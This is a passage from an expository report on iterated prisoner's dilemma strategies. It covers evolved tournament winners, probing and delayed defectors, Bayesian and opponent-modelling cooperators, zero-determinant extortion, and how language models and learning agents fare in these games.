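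- A small neural network takes in 17 facts about the match, such as the opening moves and each side's total defections.

An evolutionary algorithm trained most of these programs over 500 generations of 40 candidates, keeping the best ten from each generation. Candidates were scored on the points they earned against a large collection of opponents, with no bonus for outscoring an opponent.

Harper and colleagues then ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times, with 200 rounds in each match. The best lookup table averaged 2.96 points a round, and tit-for-tat never came first. But the lookup table won only about 48 of its 175 matches, while the strategy that always defects won about 162. The best trained programs never defected first, so they cooperated fully with one another and with other strong strategies. They made their extra points against weaker programs that defected first and then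 gave in when the trained programs retaliated.

The simplest trained strategy, which looks only at the last round, shows how this can work. Its four probabilities of cooperating, in the order used earlier, are 1, 0.52, 0 and 0.12, compared with 1, 0, 1 and 0 for tit-for-tat. Like tit-for-tat, it keeps up mutual cooperation, but it forgives about half the defections against it. The big difference is the third number, which applies when the strategy has defected and its partner has cooperated. Tit-for-tat then goes back to cooperating, while the trained strategy keeps defecting as long as the partner cooperates.

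Against a partner who tosses a coin each round, this rule averages 2.70 points and the partner averages 1.21. When tit-for-tat plays the same partner, each averages 2.25. The same trait would be a drawback with a well-meaning partner who defects once by mistake and then tries to make up for it.

Longer memory also lets a program tell its partners apart. Harper and colleagues found that lookup tables generally did better if they included the opening moves, which remain a clue to the partner's type throughout the match.

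Glynatsi and Knight (2020) point out in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* that some of this success was to be expected, because the programs trained on the same strategies they later met. The 272-strategy tournament was a partial check on this, since it added dozens of entries from 1980, most of which were probably not in the training set. The best lookup table and the best hidden Markov model kept first and second place. A handwritten relative of tit-for-tat called Omega TFT, which tries to break cycles of retaliation, rose from twelfth to third.

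Handwritten programs can also win when errors are common. A program called DBS, which models its partner and allows for accidents, came first in about three quarters of Harper and colleagues' runs with 5% errors, but it didn't win with 1% errors.

### Axelrod's advice, revised

Axelrod drew practical advice from tit-for-tat's success. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) revised that advice in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, using about 45,600 tournaments, each with 3 to 195 randomly chosen strategies.

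| Axelrod's advice | Revised advice |
|---|---|
| Don't be envious of a partner's score | Be a little envious |
| Be nice: never defect first | Be nice if there are no errors or matches are long |
| Punish defection, and forgive when cooperation resumes | Punish more readily in short matches and be more generous when there are errors |
| Keep it simple | Cleverness is fine |
| (no equivalent) | Match the field's average rate of cooperation |

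The two lists differ less on niceness than they first appear to. In tournaments with a fixed number of rounds and no errors, more cooperative strategies still tended to rank higher. In shorter matches, however, Glynatsi and Knight found that defecting strategies took the top places once the chance of a match ending after each round reached about 10%. Cooperating is the best reply to tit-for-tat until that chance reaches a third, so defecting strategies came out on top in a mixed field at a much lower chance of ending than the theory for a single known partner would suggest.

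The evidence on forgiveness is less clear. Strategies that cooperated more often after being exploited tended to rank lower, yet many tournament winners cooperated about half the time in that situation. Forgiveness may help only alongside other good responses, which a simple correlation can't show.

I'm most cautious about the last piece of advice. Winners usually cooperated about as often as the average entrant. The 2024 study suggests that this explains tit-for-tat's early success, because a program that copies its partner's moves ends up cooperating about as often as the partner does. But an entrant can't observe the average in advance, and a program that cooperated at random at the same rate would do badly.

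### What a ranking can show

A good rank shows that a program did well against a particular set of opponents, with each opponent counting equally. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, show how much the set of opponents mattered in Axelrod's first tournament. (Amnon Rapoport, the lead author, is not the Rapoport who submitted tit-for-tat.) The top eight programs never defected first and scored close to 600 against one another, so their order depended mainly on their scores against the other seven. Against one of these, called Downing, tit-for-tat scored 597 points and the third-placed program, Nydegger, scored 158. Averaged over 15 matches, that difference gave tit-for-tat an advantage of 29 points a match. Its final lead over Nydegger was only 18 points a match, so Nydegger would have beaten it if Downing had not been entered.

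Rapoport and colleagues also divided the 15 programs into three groups of five in every possible way and had the group winners play a final. Tit-for-tat won only 11% of these tournaments, while two other programs won 30% and 25%. However, both of those programs beat tit-for-tat by 600 to 595, the score that results from cooperating for 198 rounds and defecting in the last two. Their advantage came from knowing when the match would end, which Axelrod's second tournament ruled out. These results are therefore weaker evidence against tit-for-tat than the percentages suggest.

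Tit-for-tat won no matches, so ranking the programs by wins instead of points would have put it last. The program in eleventh place on points won twelve matches. In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs, those that won more matches tended to score fewer points. Points are the better measure of how well an agent does for itself, but someone choosing an agent to outdo a single rival might care more about wins.

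A ranking is also based on a fixed set of programs, although people may stop using those that do badly. Axelrod ran a simulation in which the number of copies of each program grew or shrank with its score. Exploiters did well at first, then declined as the soft programs they exploited disappeared. The same would happen to Tester. In long matches without errors, it outscores tit-for-tat while there are plenty of tit-for-two-tats players to exploit. Once those are gone, tit-for-tat scores 1 point a match more than Tester does, whether the opponent is tit-for-tat or Tester.

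## Defectors that work out a partner's rule

Tester and Tranquilizer run one fixed test on every partner. An adaptive defector instead infers whatever rule its partner follows and plays the best reply to it, which is sometimes to cooperate. Once its rule is known, a conditional cooperator is safe only if cooperation is the best reply to that rule.

### The best reply to each rule

The averages below are points per round in a long match without errors.

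| Partner's rule | Best reply | Holds when | Adaptive agent's average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Always defect | always | 5 | 0 |
| Always defect | Always defect | always | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | Always defect | always | 3 | 0.5 |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | δ ≥ 2/3 | 3 | 3 |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate | δ ≥ 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | Alternate, defecting first | δ ≥ 0.46 | 4 | 1.5 |
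| Win-stay, lose-shift | Always defect | δ < 1 | 3 | 0.5 |

Generous tit-for-tat belongs with tit-for-tat as long as its forgiveness stays under the limit worked out earlier.

The last row may be surprising, given how well win-stay, lose-shift does in some evolutionary simulations. The strategy cooperates with a permanent defector every second round, so the defector gets 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, with an expected total of (5 + δ)/(1 − δ²). This is 2/(1 + δ) more than the 3/(1 − δ) from steady cooperation. The defector therefore gains only one or two points over a whole match, while the partner loses an average of 2.5 points a round. The result depends on these payoffs, where 5 and 1 average exactly 3. If the temptation were 4.5, cooperating would be the best reply when δ is at least 0.75.

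### Learning the rule from the moves

If a partner's moves depend only on the last round, an agent can learn the partner's rule by counting how often the partner cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes. Hutter (2023), in *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describes a program called ISO that does this, giving recent rounds slightly more weight. ISO then calculates which four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome, would earn it the most from there on.

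Programs that work out a partner's rule do well against simple strategies. *The Art of War* (Lee, Harper and Fryer, 2014) presents an "information player" that identifies its partners from the record of play and cooperates with its own kind. It invades populations of essentially all the well-known memory-one strategies, including tit-for-tat, more easily than a neutral newcomer would. *A Predictive Strategy for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2020) reports that PREDICTOR, a program that models its opponent and looks ahead, won a simulated tournament under various settings. *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* (2019) reports that remembering more than one round also helps when there are several kinds of partner.

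In the 1990s, Carmel and Markovitch took another approach, with a learner that modelled its partner as a finite-state machine and computed the best machine to play against it. *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (2011) points out that such a learner has to be more powerful than its partner, and that nobody knew whether two of them would converge when playing each other.

Always cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger all cooperate every round with a partner who cooperates, so an agent can't tell them apart while it keeps cooperating. It has to defect to find out which rule its partner follows, and *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) warns that exploratory moves like this can change the partner's behaviour. Existing methods look ahead to estimate the value of a test, but the computation grows exponentially.

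### What a test defection costs

Suppose a prober defects in round 1 of a 50-round match and cooperates in round 2. If its partner cooperates in round 2, the prober defects for the rest of the match. If the partner defects in round 2, the prober cooperates again in round 3, and defects from then on only if the partner defects in round 3 too.

| Partner | Cooperating throughout | Probing | Difference |
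|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 150 | 248 | +98 |
| Tit-for-tat | 150 | 149 | −1 |
| Grim trigger | 150 | 52 | −98 |

(Even a prober that recognised grim trigger immediately would lose 96, since it could collect only 5 points and then 1 in each of 49 rounds.)

Tit-for-tat is a poor deterrent to probing because a prober loses so little by testing it. In a population of tit-for-tat players, probing raises a player's average score once just over 1% are unconditional cooperators. At 5%, a prober gains about 4 points a match on average. Each percentage point of the population that is grim instead of tit-for-tat cuts that gain by nearly one point, so about 4% grim players are enough to eliminate it. Testing later in the match doesn't help the prober, because the possible gain and the possible loss shrink together.

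Grim players provide this protection at a loss to themselves. A grim player scores 57 in a match with a prober, while a tit-for-tat player scores 149. So when probers are present, selection works against the strategy that deters them, and everyone else benefits without taking that loss.

Some language models may be grim players. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers and classed three Gemini models as "grudge-holders". Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 83.6% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 0.3% of the time after its partner had defected. Affonso likens this to grim trigger, but tit-for-tat would also score zero on the second measure. The two rules differ in whether they resume cooperation once a partner that defected cooperates again, and these rates don't isolate that case.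 A defector that probes such a model might therefore lose 1 point if it plays tit-for-tat, or nearly 100 if it plays grim trigger.

### A language model as the adaptive defector

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, recorded, sentence by sentence, what a reasoning model inferred about its partner as it chose each move. The model was a 14-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1, small by current standards, and the payoffs were the same as in this report. The model played 50 games against each of five fixed strategies. Its prompt showed the last ten rounds and gave a 70% chance of another round after each one, although every game lasted 30 rounds.

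Against an unconditional cooperator, the model came to play the best reply in the table, which is to defect. In one game it cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23. Across all 50 games, its average probability of defecting rose from 0.60 in the first ten rounds to 0.98 in the last ten.

The model did much worse against partners who react. Grim trigger looks just like an unconditional cooperator until the first defection, and the model usually triggered its retaliation by defecting. Against tit-for-tat, the model ended its reasoning with the right identification only about half the time. Reasoning made its choices worse, as the probability it gave to the best move fell from 0.71 before reasoning to 0.35 after. In 94.6% of the rounds where it ended up wrong about tit-for-tat, it had reached the right answer earlier in its reasoning and then changed it.

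The usual mistake was to take tit-for-tat for a permanent defector after many mutual defections. This is partly understandable, because after ten such rounds the visible history fits both strategies. But the model could have told them apart by cooperating twice in a row. If each round has a 70% chance of being followed by another, this earns an average of 7 points against tit-for-tat, compared with 3.3 for continuing to defect. Against a permanent defector, it earns 1.7 points less than continuing to defect. It's worth trying if there is at least about a one-in-three chance that the partner is playing tit-for-tat.

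So a weak adaptive defector can harm a tit-for-tat player without gaining anything. Cooperation is provably the best reply to tit-for-tat, but that protects an agent only from partners who find that reply. In these games, cooperating with tit-for-tat was also only slightly better than alternating, worth 10 points compared with 9.8 at δ = 0.7.

### Defecting in the last round

Even a partner that has correctly identified tit-for-tat should defect in the final round if it knows which round that is. The defector gains 2 points and the other player loses 3. No conditional rule, however harsh, can prevent this, because it can punish a defection only in a later round.

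If both players expect this, defection spreads back to the first round. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) gives a short proof of this for the donation game.

Affonso told the models that they would play ten rounds, and few behaved as the proof predicts. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in round 1 and stayed above 54% through round 9, then never cooperated in round 10. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round. Claude Opus 4.6 started at close to 100% and still cooperated 56.9% of the time in round 10, while people typically cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in the final round. Affonso suggests that Claude may treat cooperation as valuable in itself.

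That reading is plausible, but it isn't the only one. The rates cover ten cooperation games. The newest models faced fixed strategies, some of which always defect, and Claude Opus 4.6 rarely cooperated after a defection. Its cooperation could therefore have declined over the ten rounds because it was reciprocating, without considering the end of the game. These models also played each combination of game and opponent only once. Cooperation rates can change greatly between model generations, so a designer shouldn't assume that a newer version will behave the same way in the last round.

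Smaller models seem not to work backwards from the last round. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that none of the models it tested did so. A 32-billion-parameter model cooperated more when the prompt described an open-ended game than when it gave a fixed length, but the smaller models in the study ignored the game's length.

The simplest defence is to keep the last round secret. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), language models played 15 rounds with the payoffs used here. The prompt gave the current round number but not the total, and cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% throughout. The players could also send each other messages, which may have helped. Deployed agents will often be able to guess when a contract or project is about to finish, so this defence won't always be available.

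### Waiting until the stakes are high

A patient defector can cooperate until one round matters much more than the others and then defect, even if it doesn't know when the relationship will end.

Suppose all the payoffs in one round are k times their usual size, then return to normal. Defecting in that round gains 2k points. Against tit-for-tat, the defector loses 3 points by making amends in the next round, or 3δ allowing for the chance that the match ends first. With δ = 0.9, the defector comes out ahead if k exceeds 1.35. Against grim trigger, the defector loses 2 points in every later round, for an expected loss of 2δ/(1 − δ) = 18, so it comes out ahead only if k exceeds 9.

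No other rule can punish more severely than that, because a partner can always secure 1 point a round by defecting. If the reward for loyalty is ordinary mutual cooperation, then at δ = 0.9 no conditional strategy can deter defection in a round with more than nine times the usual stakes. Dividing a large transaction into several ordinary ones would be safer.

*When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) models partners who build up trust in order to betray it. In the model, checking a partner's move lowers a player's payoff. The trusting cooperator plays tit-for-tat until its partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by three. It then cooperates, checking its partner's move only a quarter of the time, and returns to tit-for-tat if it finds a defection. The trust-based defector also plays tit-for-tat until it reaches that threshold, but then defects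 for good.

Because the trusting cooperator checks only occasionally, a betrayer can exploit it for four rounds on average, compared with one round against tit-for-tat. With this report's usual payoffs, betraying the trusting cooperator earns more than cooperating to the end only if six or fewer rounds remain. In Han and colleagues' simulations of a donation game with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, the trusting cooperator was the most common strategy when checking reduced its payoff fairly little and matches were long. Trust-based defectors took over when matches averaged 20 rounds and all the payoffs were a thousand times larger. They also did well when the cooperators checked too rarely.

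Delayed defectors are hard to displace once they are established. In that donation game, two of them earn 3 points each before they defect against each other, while a lone tit-for-tat player earns only 2 from a match with one of them, even without subtracting any checking costs. Han and colleagues assumed the worst case, in which the defector knows exactly when its partner starts to trust it. They suggest that cooperators keep this threshold hidden.

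Economists have studied the same problem with a long-lived seller and a series of short-sighted buyers. In *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei, 2020), every type of seller gains from betraying a buyer, and buyers don't know how much. In all the equilibria that are best for the seller, the seller's conduct changes over time. A long record of good behaviour may therefore be weak evidence about what a partner will do next.

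### Cooperators that infer

Inference can serve a cooperator too. Tit-for-tat reacts to what a partner did, whereas people usually care why the partner did it. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built an agent on this idea, the Bayesian Reciprocator. It chooses the action with the highest value of

own payoff + b × partner's payoff,

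where b is its current belief, between 0 and 1, that the partner follows this same formula. With b near 1 it treats the partner's points like its own, and with b at 0 it is purely selfish.

In a game where the agent can give up 1 point to bring its partner 3, it does so whenever b is above 1/3. Because b starts at 1/2, the agent opens by cooperating. With the payoffs used here, if the agent expects its partner to cooperate, cooperating is worth 3 + 3b and defecting is worth 5, so b has to exceed 2/3. A designer would need to start the agent with more trust for it to open by cooperating.

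After each move, the agent uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about whether its partner is a fellow reciprocator, a selfish player or an unconditional altruist. It considers what each type would have done, given what the partner had reason to believe at the time, and allows for a known rate of errors. If Alice keeps her points without provocation, she is probably selfish, but if she does so just after Bob refused to give, she may be a reciprocator responding to him, and Bob shouldn't treat it as a sign of selfishness. To avoid an endless regress of beliefs about beliefs, the agent assumes that both players draw the same conclusions from the events they both saw.

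Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the Bayesian agent in games where the payoffs and available actions changed every time, which a rule like tit-for-tat can't play. In a population of ten with a 2.5% error rate, it became the most common type once pairs met at least three times. They also entered it in the repeated prisoner's dilemma against always defect, tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, win-stay, lose-shift and several others, and it was the most common strategy at nearly all the settings they tried. Cooperation among the simpler strategies broke down completely at error rates above 10%, while the Bayesian agent still did best at two to three times that rate.

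Bayesian tit-for-tat, another inferring strategy, estimates how likely its partner is to cooperate after cooperation and after defection, then cooperates with the same probabilities (Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025, *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games*). It resists invasion by many rules that react to the last move, especially selfish ones. But it raised cooperation in evolving populations when ordinary tit-for-tat was absent, so inferring the partner's rule may add little where the simpler strategy is available. *Inferring to C or not to C* (2023) found that a Bayesian player does better against a wider range of rules if it is somewhat less generous than it believes its partner to be, although being more generous works better when cooperation is very profitable.

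### Forgiving first, adapting later

Hutter combined reciprocity with opponent modelling by switching between them. The program starts with a forgiving version of tit-for-tat that tolerates as many defections as errors could plausibly explain. Let N be the number of times it has cooperated, D the number of times its partner answered with a defection, and e the error rate. The program calculates

z = (D − eN) / √(e(1 − e)N),

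using 1 as the denominator if the square root is smaller. After its first few rounds, it cooperates as long as z is below 2 and otherwise plays tit-for-tat.

Meanwhile it builds the ISO model of its partner. After at least ten rounds, it switches to the calculated best reply if the predicted gain is statistically significant and more than 0.1 points a round. These conditions stop it from giving up a good relationship for a doubtful gain. In 400-round matches against the 239 strategies of the Axelrod library, the program outscored every earlier champion, both without errors and with error rates up to 10%.

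It did poorly against a copy of itself. Each copy infers that the other is forgiving and that defecting would earn more points, so it starts to defect. Both then update their models and conclude that they face a defector, which is now true. Hutter's remedy is to return to forgiving tit-for-tat if adapting has brought significantly lower payoffs than cooperating did before. With this rule, two copies lose some points early on and then usually recover.

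The collapse shows a general problem with opponent models. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) notes that methods of this type treat the partner's strategy as fixed apart from occasional changes, and do not account for the possibility that the partner is modelling them in return.

### Fooling a cooperator that models its partner

A partner who knows that the other agent is drawing conclusions from its moves can choose moves that mislead it. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can fake their agent's behaviour without adopting it, and that the agent would detect someone who merely looks like a cooperator after a few defections. This argument is convincing for a badge or reputation that affects only the agent's starting belief, but less convincing for a partner who cooperates for a long time before defecting.

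A simplified Bayesian agent starts with even odds that its partner is a fellow reciprocator or a selfish player, and considers no other possibility. With a 2.5% error rate, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' formula multiplies the odds that the partner is a reciprocator by 78 after each cooperative move and divides them by 78 after each defection. It therefore takes ten defections in a row to cancel ten rounds of cooperation, and the agent keeps cooperating for most or all of that time. A patient defector, which cooperates first and defects later, fits neither hypothesis, because the selfish player in the agent's model maximises its payoff one game at a time and would never have cooperated for ten rounds. The evolutionary tests didn't include a patient defector either.

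Hutter's forgiving rule limits the damage better because the number of unexplained defections it allows grows with the square root of the number of rounds. At a 5% error rate, a partner who has cooperated for 100 rounds straight can defect about ten times in a row before the rule responds, compared with about 100 times for the simplified Bayesian agent. When errors are very rare, the rule allows at most two unexplained defections.

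An agent could also give less weight to old evidence, as ISO does, because agents with long memories are easier to betray. Language models appear to adjust quickly without special design. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, found that they respond within a few rounds when a partner changes strategy partway through a match. But an agent with a short memory is more likely to give up on a partner that would have cooperated again. The model that Tirapongprasert and colleagues studied saw only ten rounds of history, so after a long run of mutual defection it had no record of tit-for-tat ever having cooperated.

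An agent can be exploited even when its model of its partner is perfect. Some memory-one strategies are designed so that the best reply to them gives them more than 3 points a round and leaves the other player with less. An agent that plays the best reply to every memory-one partner will accept the lower score, so its partners can do better by exploiting it than by cooperating. Hutter therefore added a second safeguard, which returns the program to forgiving tit-for-tat whenever its partner is earning significantly more than 3 points a round. Because the final version deliberately gives up the best reply to such partners, it scored slightly lower against the library than the version without safeguards, but still higher than the earlier champions.

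## Extortion and learning agents

Hutter's program needed its last safeguard because some strategies exploit a partner's best reply. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a memory-one player can do this alone. With the right choice of its four cooperation probabilities, it can fix a linear relation between the two players' long-run average scores that the partner cannot change. They called these rules zero-determinant strategies, after a determinant that vanishes in their proof. A longer memory doesn't help the partner, because for any longer-memory strategy it might use, some memory-one strategy would give the zero-determinant player exactly the same score.

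### How one player fixes the relation

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, gave a proof that needs no determinants, only careful counting. Take a long match and let v(CC), v(CD), v(DC) and v(DD) be the shares of rounds with each outcome, the agent's own move first. Let p₁ to p₄ be its probabilities of cooperating after those outcomes. The agent cooperates in a share v(CC) + v(CD) of all rounds. Counting the same thing one round later gives p₁v(CC) + p₂v(CD) + p₃v(DC) + p₄v(DD). The two counts differ only at the ends of the match, so in the long run

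(p₁ − 1)v(CC) + (p₂ − 1)v(CD) + p₃v(DC) + p₄v(DD) = 0.

The partner can shift the four shares, but only the agent chooses their multipliers. Suppose the agent wants its surplus over the 1 point of mutual defection to be three times its partner's. For each outcome, it subtracts 1 from both players' payoffs, then subtracts three times the partner's result from its own. It sets each multiplier to a fixed fraction φ of that difference. The left-hand side then equals φ times the difference between the agent's average surplus and three times the partner's. Since this must be zero, the agent's average surplus is three times its partner's. Press and Dyson call the 3 the extortion factor, χ. Here φ can be anything up to 1/13, and they used the midpoint, 1/26.

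| Last round | Own payoff − 1 | Partner's payoff − 1 | Own − 3 × partner's | Multiplier (÷ 26) | Chance of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 2 | 2 | −4 | −2/13 | 11/13 |
| C, D | −1 | 4 | −13 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| D, C | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| D, D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A partner that always defects against this rule soon gets 1 point a round, and so does the extortioner. A partner that cooperates at random half the time gets 1.52, and the extortioner gets 2.56. If the partner always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, which gives the partner 1.91 and the extortioner 3.73. No strategy earns the partner more than 1.91, so its best reply is to always cooperate, even though the extortioner gets more.

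A partner can give in to extortion without understanding it. Press and Dyson simulated a partner that changed its strategy in small steps, each of which raised its own score, against an extortioner with a factor of 5. In every run they tried, the partner reached the highest score it could get against the extortioner, which was 1.59, while the extortioner got 3.94. They had no proof that this always happens. As the factor grows, the extortioner's best score rises toward a limit of 4.33, but the partner's falls toward 1, which it could have got by defecting.

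Other zero-determinant strategies, called equalisers, hold the partner's average score at a chosen value between 1 and 3. According to *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (Press and Dyson, 2012), Press found them by accident when a search program he had written kept crashing. It crashed because it assumed that a player's strategy must affect that player's own score, which isn't true against an equaliser.

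### Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family

With an extortion factor of 1 and φ at its maximum of 1/5, the recipe gives the probabilities 1, 0, 1 and 0, which is tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat therefore also fixes the relation between the two players' payoffs, but it makes them equal.

The five-point bound from earlier also follows from the counting argument. The two counts of cooperation differ by at most one move in a match of any length, so the relation can be off by at most 1/φ points in total. That is 5 points for tit-for-tat and 26 on average for the extortioner in the table. An error of 26 points is negligible over 1,000 rounds but large enough to hide the relation over ten, so this kind of extortion needs long matches.

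When an extortioner meets tit-for-tat, both relations have to hold together. One player's surplus must be three times the other's and also equal to it, so both surpluses are zero. If both open with cooperation, they last about nine rounds on average before the first mutual defection, after which neither ever cooperates again. Working through the rules for other partners gives these long-run averages:

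| Partner | Extortioner (factor 3) | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/3 | 2.62 | 1.54 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.36 | 1.45 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 |
| Another extortioner | 1 | 1 |

Of these partners, only the unconditional cooperator gives the extortioner more than the 3 points it would get from mutual cooperation. But an agent that knew it faced such a partner would get 5 points by always defecting, which is better than extortion. So extortion makes sense mainly against partners who aren't cooperating yet but can learn to.

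Nobody gets ahead of tit-for-tat here, but it earns only 1 point a round, when giving in would have earned it 1.91.

### Refusing an unfair split

A partner who expects the extortioner to reconsider its strategy has a reason to refuse to cooperate. Refusal loses the partner 0.91 points a round and the extortioner 2.73. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. The partner gains nothing by refusing if the extortioner will not reconsider.

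People seem to respond to this difference. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched people with either an extortionate or a generous partner. The extortioners outscored every person they played but earned less than the generous partners did, because people refused to cooperate fully. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports the opposite result from longer games in which people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortioners in those games averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation. Knowing that the partner was a machine may have persuaded people that refusing to cooperate was pointless, but the extra rounds also gave them more time to learn which choices earned more.

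In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) reversed Press and Dyson's set-up by fixing the partner's strategy and letting the extortioner adjust its factor to score as much as possible. Against some fixed strategies, which they call unbending, the extortioner scores less as it raises its factor. Generous zero-determinant strategies are an example. They use 3 points as the baseline instead of 1, so the generous player takes the larger loss when cooperation falls short. The table shows the extortioner's score against a generous partner whose shortfall from 3 points is always twice the extortioner's.

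| Extortion factor | Extortioner | Generous partner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fair) | 3 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.11 | 1.22 |

A self-interested extortioner therefore lowers its demand until the split is fair. The trained memory-one strategy from the tournaments also does not yield to extortion, and it limits a factor-3 extortioner to 1.91 points.

A player that refuses to give in to an extortioner scores poorly until the extortioner changes its strategy, which never happens if the extortioner doesn't learn. In a head-to-head match, an adaptive player therefore tends to give in to a fixed one. This puts an AI agent that keeps updating its policy at a disadvantage, because a partner with a frozen policy can dictate how the payoffs are split.

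### Extortioners in populations

Extortion does much worse when successful strategies spread, because extortioners then meet each other more often and earn 1 point each. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) makes the same point with an equaliser, a strategy that holds every partner to 2 points. The equaliser beats win-stay, lose-shift in every long match, by 2.45 points to 2. But win-stay, lose-shift players earn 3 points from one another, while equalisers earn only 2. Win-stay, lose-shift took over even when it started with a tenth of the population.

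Adami and Hintze then filled simulated populations of 1,024 agents with the equaliser and let its probabilities of cooperating mutate. It evolved into a forgiving cooperator, with a 42% chance of cooperating even after mutual defection.

Extortion can do better in very small populations, because an agent that lowers its partners' scores also lowers the scores of much of its competition. For example, a single factor-3 extortioner in a group of win-stay, lose-shift players averages 2.36 points. In a group of three, the other two average 2.23 each, so the extortioner is ahead. In a group of four, the other three average 2.48 each, so it is behind. In Hilbe and colleagues' 2012 simulations of the donation game, where mutants could use any memory-one strategy, selection stopped favouring extortion once there were more than about ten players.

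Extortioners can still help cooperation get started. An extortioner among permanent defectors gets the same payoff as they do, so extortioners can become more common by chance. Once they are common, cooperating yields a higher payoff than defecting, which it never does among permanent defectors. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen tested this in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (2013) by excluding extortioners and near-extortioners from their simulations. Average payoffs fell at every population size, and large populations hardly ever reached cooperation.

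Generous strategies usually replace the extortioners. With the payoffs used here, the generous strategy from the last table can cooperate with probabilities 1, 1/8, 1 and 1/4. Against a permanent defector, it averages 0.78 points to the defector's 1.89. But two copies earn 3 points each, and a rule of this type came first when Knight and colleagues enlarged Axelrod's tournament.

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculated how generous such a strategy can be before newcomers have more than a 1/N chance of replacing it, which is the chance if selection favoured neither strategy. In a donation game with N players and weak selection, its loss relative to mutual cooperation can be at most (2N − 1)/(N + 1) times its partner's loss. This limit is 1.73 for ten players and 1.97 for a hundred, and it is always below 2. Strategies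 within the limit are protected against newcomers with any length of memory. In simulations, populations that could explore all memory-one strategies spent over 100 times longer near these generous strategies than chance would predict, except when the populations were very small.

Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen found that generous players can still be invaded indirectly, as tit-for-tat can, when unconditional cooperators spread and selfish strategies then exploit them.

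Extortion can last when the two players come from separate populations, because extortioners then never meet each other. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund simulated hosts and the microbes living inside them, with the microbes evolving faster. The microbes gained at first because they could adjust quickly to their hosts. In the long run, the hosts evolved extortion and took more than 90% of the surplus on average. A company's slowly changing agents might similarly come to extort a customer's quickly adapting ones, although the simulation did not model companies.

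### Why selfish learners end up defecting

So far, one player has usually kept a fixed strategy. If both players learn by trial and error, neither has much reason to cooperate at the start.

In the donation game, cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b. Suppose a partner cooperates with probability p after the agent cooperates and q after the agent defects. If the agent cooperates in a share x of rounds, its partner cooperates in a share q + (p − q)x. Each additional round of cooperation therefore costs the agent c and returns (p − q)b on average. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, call p − q the partner's degree of reciprocity. Cooperating more raises the agent's payoff only if p − q is above c/b, the same threshold that determines which last-move rules are equilibria.

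With b = 2 and c = 1, the threshold is 1/2. If learners start with random values of p and q, only one in eight has a degree of reciprocity above the threshold. Most learners therefore raise their score by cooperating less, and as they do so they become less responsive, which gives their partners even less reason to cooperate. Once both learners in a pair always defect, either one would lower its own score by making any small change.

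McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, measured how often two selfish learners end up cooperating. They started both players with random memory-one strategies in the same donation game. Each player repeatedly tried a slightly different strategy and kept it if its own payoff rose, until neither had found an improvement in 10,000 attempts. About 6% of the 100,000 runs ended in mutual cooperation, and most of the others ended in mutual defection.

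Changing only one of the two learners reversed this. The new learner tries to raise the pair's total payoff and to reduce the gap between the two payoffs, giving the gap more weight when it is large. Mutual defection leaves no gap, so from that starting point the new learner tries some cooperation to raise the total. It then shifts towards a strategy that rewards cooperation, and its selfish partner learns to cooperate because cooperating now earns it a higher payoff.

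McAvoy and colleagues found that fair-minded learners displace selfish ones if players change their way of learning much more slowly than their strategies. When both change at a similar pace, selfish learning wins, because the quick gains from exploiting a fair-minded learner then outweigh the gains from the cooperation that would have followed.

### Anticipating how a partner will learn

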